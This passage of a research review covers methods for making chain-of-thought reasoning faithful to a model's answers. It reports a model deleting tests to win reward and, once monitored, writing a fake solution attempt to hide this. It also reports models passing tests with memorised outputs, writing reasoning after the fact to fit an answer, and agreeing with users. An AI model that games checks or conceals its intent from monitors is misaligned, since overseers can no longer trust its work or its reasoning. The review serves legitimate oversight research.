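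The decline doesn't seem inevitable, because closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more consistent. Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and its chain of thought agreed with that answer, which helped preserve consistency. But when they combined this reward with training examples that contained both helpful and misleading captions or opening thoughts, the model learned to follow the helpful ones, which earned the full reward, and didn't learn to tell them from the misleading ones.

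### Writing text to fit the answer

A model can earn a reward for agreement by letting its steps decide the answer, or by choosing the answer first and writing steps that lead there. For example, it can write 12, 18 and 13 if it already has the correct answer, 13, or 14, 20 and 15 if a hint has biased it toward 15. A judge or a follower will find agreement in both cases, so the consistency that Zhao and colleagues preserved is not evidence that the answers depended on the text.

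Models do change what they write under this sort of pressure without changing what they do. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes an OpenAI experiment with programming tasks in which a model could earn its reward by deleting the tests. When OpenAI rewarded only the outcome, the model openly wrote that it would delete them. When a monitor penalised such statements, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the problem, then deleted the tests anyway.

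To deal with this objection, a method has to either restrict how the model produces its answer or test the text against something other than that answer.

### Limiting the direct route from the question

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the first of these by prompting alone. A model asked whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch first splits the question into smaller ones, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. In "factored decomposition", it answers each of these in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the original question. It then sees the original question and the smaller answers, and chooses its final answer. In a simpler version, it writes all the smaller questions and answers in a single response.

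The table gives averages over four sets of questions. The middle rows come from tests that Lanham and colleagues used, which cut the reasoning short or add mistakes to it. In these rows, higher numbers mean that the answer depends more on the written reasoning.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one conversation | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
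| Effect of cutting the reasoning | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Effect of mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt is biased | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

This is decent evidence against the objection, because damaging the text wouldn't change the answer if the text merely matched an answer the model had already settled on. The separate conversations also help keep a bias in the question out of the smaller answers, but the model still sees the biased question when it chooses what to ask and again at the end. The method lowers accuracy by about 4 points, leaving it only 2 points above answering without any reasoning.

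Jia and colleagues try to build a similar restriction into reinforcement learning. They change how the model learns from its attempts and rewards, but leave the attempts and rewards as they are. They test four versions.

| Method | What changes when the model learns from an attempt |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer can't draw directly on the question |
| Gradient mask | The answer can draw on the question, but training doesn't reinforce that connection |
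| CoT Gradient | Only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the changes in the model's weights |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, so the model has to cope without relying on it too closely |

In the first experiment, a small model solved arithmetic problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. The guess was right 75% of the time. As ordinary training went on, the model followed wrong hints more often but seldom wrote the hinted number in its chain. All four methods made the number appear much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong. But any chain containing the number counted as mentioning the hint, even if it gave a made-up derivation of that number.

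A second test is more relevant to the objection. Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number either in the question or in the chain, and measured how far each change shifted the probabilities of the answers (KL):

(|KL_chain| − |KL_question|) / (|KL_chain| + |KL_question|).

The result is 1 if only the chain matters and −1 if only the question does. It became increasingly negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with the two masks and CoT Gradient. Models trained with the masks or CoT Gradient gave answers that depended more on the chain's text, but may not have depended on the reasoning in it. If the changed number was also the chain's conclusion, the model could have copied it, as Garcia's small model copied wrong last lines.

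The gains didn't extend to every task. In a code-repair experiment, models learned under every method to pass the visible tests with a table of memorised outputs instead of a real fix. With ordinary training, the table almost never appeared in the chain of thought. It appeared far more often with the update mask, CoT Gradient and FACT, but the gradient mask did no better than ordinary training. In a third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CoT Gradient on mathematics without hints later followed wrong hints about as often as one with ordinary training. Its chains of thought continued to reflect the hints, while the other model's did so less and less.

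### Giving credit step by step

Gui and colleagues address the problem in the first table, that every step in an attempt gets the same credit. Their questions require facts from several documents, and the dataset records which facts are necessary. A verifier gives each step s a value V(s) of 1 if it relies only on those facts and 0 otherwise. In the version that worked best, they multiply each step's share of the training signal by

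M = V(s) if A > 0, and M = 1 − V(s) if A ≤ 0.

Training therefore reinforces only the supported steps in an attempt with a positive advantage, and discourages only the unsupported steps in an attempt with a negative one. Under a similar rule for arithmetic, training would not reinforce 3 × 4 = 14 in the second attempt at the pens problem or discourage the sound steps in the fourth.

The share of supported steps in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary GRPO produced no meaningful improvement. Across three benchmarks, the model gave wrong answers 7.3% of the time, compared with 14.4% under GRPO, and the two models gave right answers about equally often. Most of the difference in wrong answers probably comes from a second change, a reward that penalises wrong answers more than unnecessary refusals, because that change alone brought wrong answers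 down to 8.8%.

*FaithRL* does not answer the objection, because a model that already has its answer can pick out the facts that support it and write them down, and every step will pass. Gui and colleagues measured whether the evidence supports the steps, but did not measure whether changing the steps would change the answer. The method should still reduce the number of right answers with bad reasoning, at least where someone has recorded the necessary evidence.

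### Predicting the answer to a different question

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) ask a model the same question with and without a hint. A second model, the simulator, reads the hinted question and the first model's chain of thought and answer, then predicts what the first model answers without the hint. Training rewards chains of thought that lead to correct predictions.

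An argument written to fit the answer isn't enough here. In the cancer example, the chain about pollutants supports "fish", so the simulator would probably predict "fish" even without the hint. But the model answers "obesity" without it, so the chain fails. Attributing every answer to the hint also leads to wrong predictions whenever the hint made no difference.

When a chain fails, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and training favors the new version over the old. In one case, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B called the act minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion. It then answered no.

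On a set of logic questions, training raised the simulator's detection rate for hint-driven answers from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A control simulator that was given the answer but not the chain didn't improve, so the gain came from the chain's text. Training also helped with kinds of hint that the model hadn't seen before. It did little for hints against an option, such as a label marking it incorrect. For these, the combined score for detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an option.

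Hase and Potts also replaced the hints with more general changes, such as asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. The simulator's accuracy on the logic questions then rose by only about 2 percentage points. In the main experiment, the control also improved on two of the four datasets, which means the model's answers there had become more predictable without its reasoning becoming more informative.

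This method answers the objection differently from the restrictions on the question. The model still follows hints, and it can still decide on an answer before writing its reasoning. The rewritten chains are post-hoc by design, since the model adds the admission when it already has its answer. The method makes the report more accurate, which helps someone who wants to know what influenced an answer, but it doesn't show that the steps produced the answer.

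Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general form of this training. They argue that developers should also reward consistency between a model's responses to related inputs, because judging each response separately misses many failures. For chains of thought, the experimenter changes whatever the chain presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes to match. If the pens chain relies on giving away 5 pens, changing the 5 to 6 in the question should change the answer from 13 to 12. The score is 0 if the chain explains the difference between the two answers and −1 if it doesn't.

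Pres and colleagues argue for consistency training but report no new experiments on chains of thought. They warn that a model could score well on consistency in useless ways, for example by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They therefore recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with their users.
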